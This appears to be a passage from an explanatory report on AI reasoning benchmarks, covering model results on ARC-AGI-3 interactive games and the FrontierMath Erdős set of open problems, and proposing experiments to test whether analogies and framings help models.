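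Astra's notes contain few references to arcade games. They record positions, lengths and planned moves in a compact algebra that the model invented as it played. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Opus 5 also wrote equations, including some for reflections. Algebra and computer code are also framings that models learn from text, and they suit these games because the games' rules are exact and never change. A general framing may have helped Astra where specific ones misled GPT-5.5. However, ARC Prize presents selected notes and did not count how often Astra compared a game with a known one.

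Some of the improvement may also come from training on similar games, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzles, where it gained much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, as one would expect if a familiar framing helped. On a game that combined rules in a less common way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and Ning later said that the model had improved more broadly, though by less. Astra came later still, so training on similar games may also have raised its score.

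Human guidance can mislead a model just as its own analogies can. Given a strategy that people had written for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Astra's result weakens Zahavy's general claim. To play these games well, a model must form a hypothesis about hidden rules, test it by acting, and revise it, and Astra did so efficiently. The result does not refute Zahavy's narrower claim, because the rules are combinations of simple things like movement, rotation and matching. A player has to find the right combination, whereas Einstein had to propose a principle that no physics text contained. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world.

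### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős is a test of 68 problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, created it in August 2026. Thomas Bloom selected the problems from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

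Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Most of the remaining problems had two to five unsuccessful attempts.

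Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many of them came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. It is therefore not a test score comparable to Astra's two, which came from a fixed budget and a single attempt.

The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability because the proofs must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could have the right idea but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

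Memorised answers cannot explain the successes. All of the solutions appeared after June 2026, and no model that Epoch had evaluated by the end of October had a published knowledge cutoff later than that month. The models also had no internet access. These results are therefore good evidence that a model can reach conclusions that were not in its training text.

They have less bearing on Zahavy's argument, because Erdős had already supplied the questions and Zahavy expects models to do well at proofs. He also limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. But finding the idea for a proof can require a leap of its own, and the use of Markov chains in problem 1196 looks like one. To judge whether Astra's five solutions contain a similar leap, mathematicians would have to study where each idea came from, which they had not yet done when Epoch announced the results.

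### How to measure whether a framing helped

A score combines cases where a framing helped with cases where it hurt. Suppose a model plays two games, and we count its actions with a plain design and with one that looks like Breakout. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Rules of the game | Actions with a plain design | Actions when it looks like Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of Breakout | 40 | 25 |
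| Different rules | 60 | 75 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The resemblance saved 15 actions where the rules matched and added 15 where they did not, so the average is 50 actions with or without it and shows neither effect. Researchers could build such sets of four from many games, assign the designs at random and use games that no developer had seen. They should also record which actions the model tried, since a model that treats the game as Breakout will move the supposed paddle first.

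Researchers could test this more directly by editing the notes in the Standard harness. They could stop a game halfway and continue it several times from the same position, adding the sentence "this works like Breakout" to the notes in some runs and an irrelevant sentence of the same length in others. They could also delete a comparison the model wrote itself. The model was using the comparison if its next moves change in the direction expected from it, and the comparison was only commentary if nothing changes. The harness that keeps hidden reasoning is less suitable because researchers cannot read or edit everything the model carries forward.

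A hint could show whether a model fails at a research problem because it does not find a useful analogy or because it cannot apply one. The models in *AInstein* did not draw on processor design when they had to speed up an agent. Researchers could repeat the task with a hint that mentions processor design without explaining how it helps, and give other copies a hint about an unrelated subject. If a model given the processor hint then proposes starting likely steps early, it was able to use the analogy but had failed to find it. If it still suggests saving earlier results, it either lacks knowledge of how processors work, which a direct question would reveal, or cannot apply that knowledge to the agent.
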